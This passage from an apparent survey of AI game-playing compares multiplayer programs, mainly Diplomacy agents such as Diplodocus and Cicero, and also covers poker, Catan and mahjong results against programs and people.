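| BRBot | Play exactly like the imitation network | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Play like its own | 13% | 32 |

This BRBot was newer than Gray and colleagues' program of the same name and was trained to respond to imitated human play over the whole game. Its score was close enough to the Diplodocus scores that the difference could be due to chance. However, the programs ranked in the same order in games between programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. Expecting others to play like itself took away DORA's advantage, but it still played at about the average human level.

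Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus is at least as good as expert players, but not that it outperforms the best of them. Three experts judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and one of the two as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### Negotiating with people

In full Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before giving their orders, and they can break any promise they make. A program therefore has to persuade people to help it and predict whether they will keep their word. Cicero, the program described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), combined planning with a language model.

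Cicero predicts every player's orders from both the board and the conversation so far. Its planner weighs how good those orders are for the player against how likely a person is to choose them, much as Diplodocus does. Cicero then selects orders for itself and for the player it is writing to, and its language model writes a message that fits those orders. If the plan has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, it may send Italy a request for that support. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would reveal too much. Cicero revises its plan every time it sends or receives a message.

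In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. According to *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, it faced 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Gizmodo reported that it also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. These results measure planning and negotiation together, so they don't show how much each contributed to Cicero's success.

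### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer Diplomacy programs have mostly shown improvement over other programs. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time and report that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. That makes strong programs easier to train, but it doesn't measure how well they play against people. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits programs with superhuman play in variants of Diplomacy. The matches support this for the two-player variant, but with seven players they show expert play without a clear lead over the best people.

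The 2026 textbook *Learning to Play* still cites Pluribus as the result for poker with several players. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* tests newer poker programs, but only in two-player games.

Recent tests of programs for Catan, a trading game for three or four players, have used other programs as opponents. *Agents of Change* (2025) compared language models with a program that searches two plies using alpha-beta pruning. *Seeding for Success* (2025) found that MCTS with 50 milliseconds per move and no knowledge of the game played very badly. It played much better with an evaluation function learned from games between MCTS programs that had more time. Neither comparison shows how well Catan programs play against people.

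Programs have done well against people in Japanese mahjong, a four-player game with hidden tiles. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) names Suphx as the strongest program and reports that it can beat most top players on the website Tenhou. In *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026), top human players matched the first choice of Mortal, another strong program, in 81.1% of 153,244 recorded decisions, and one of its first two choices in 94.7%. These percentages measure how similarly they play and don't show which side would win.

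Official International Mahjong is a variant of mahjong with its own rules and scoring. The program JueJong beat a human champion in the one-on-one version in 2022, but *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* still lists the four-player game as unsolved.
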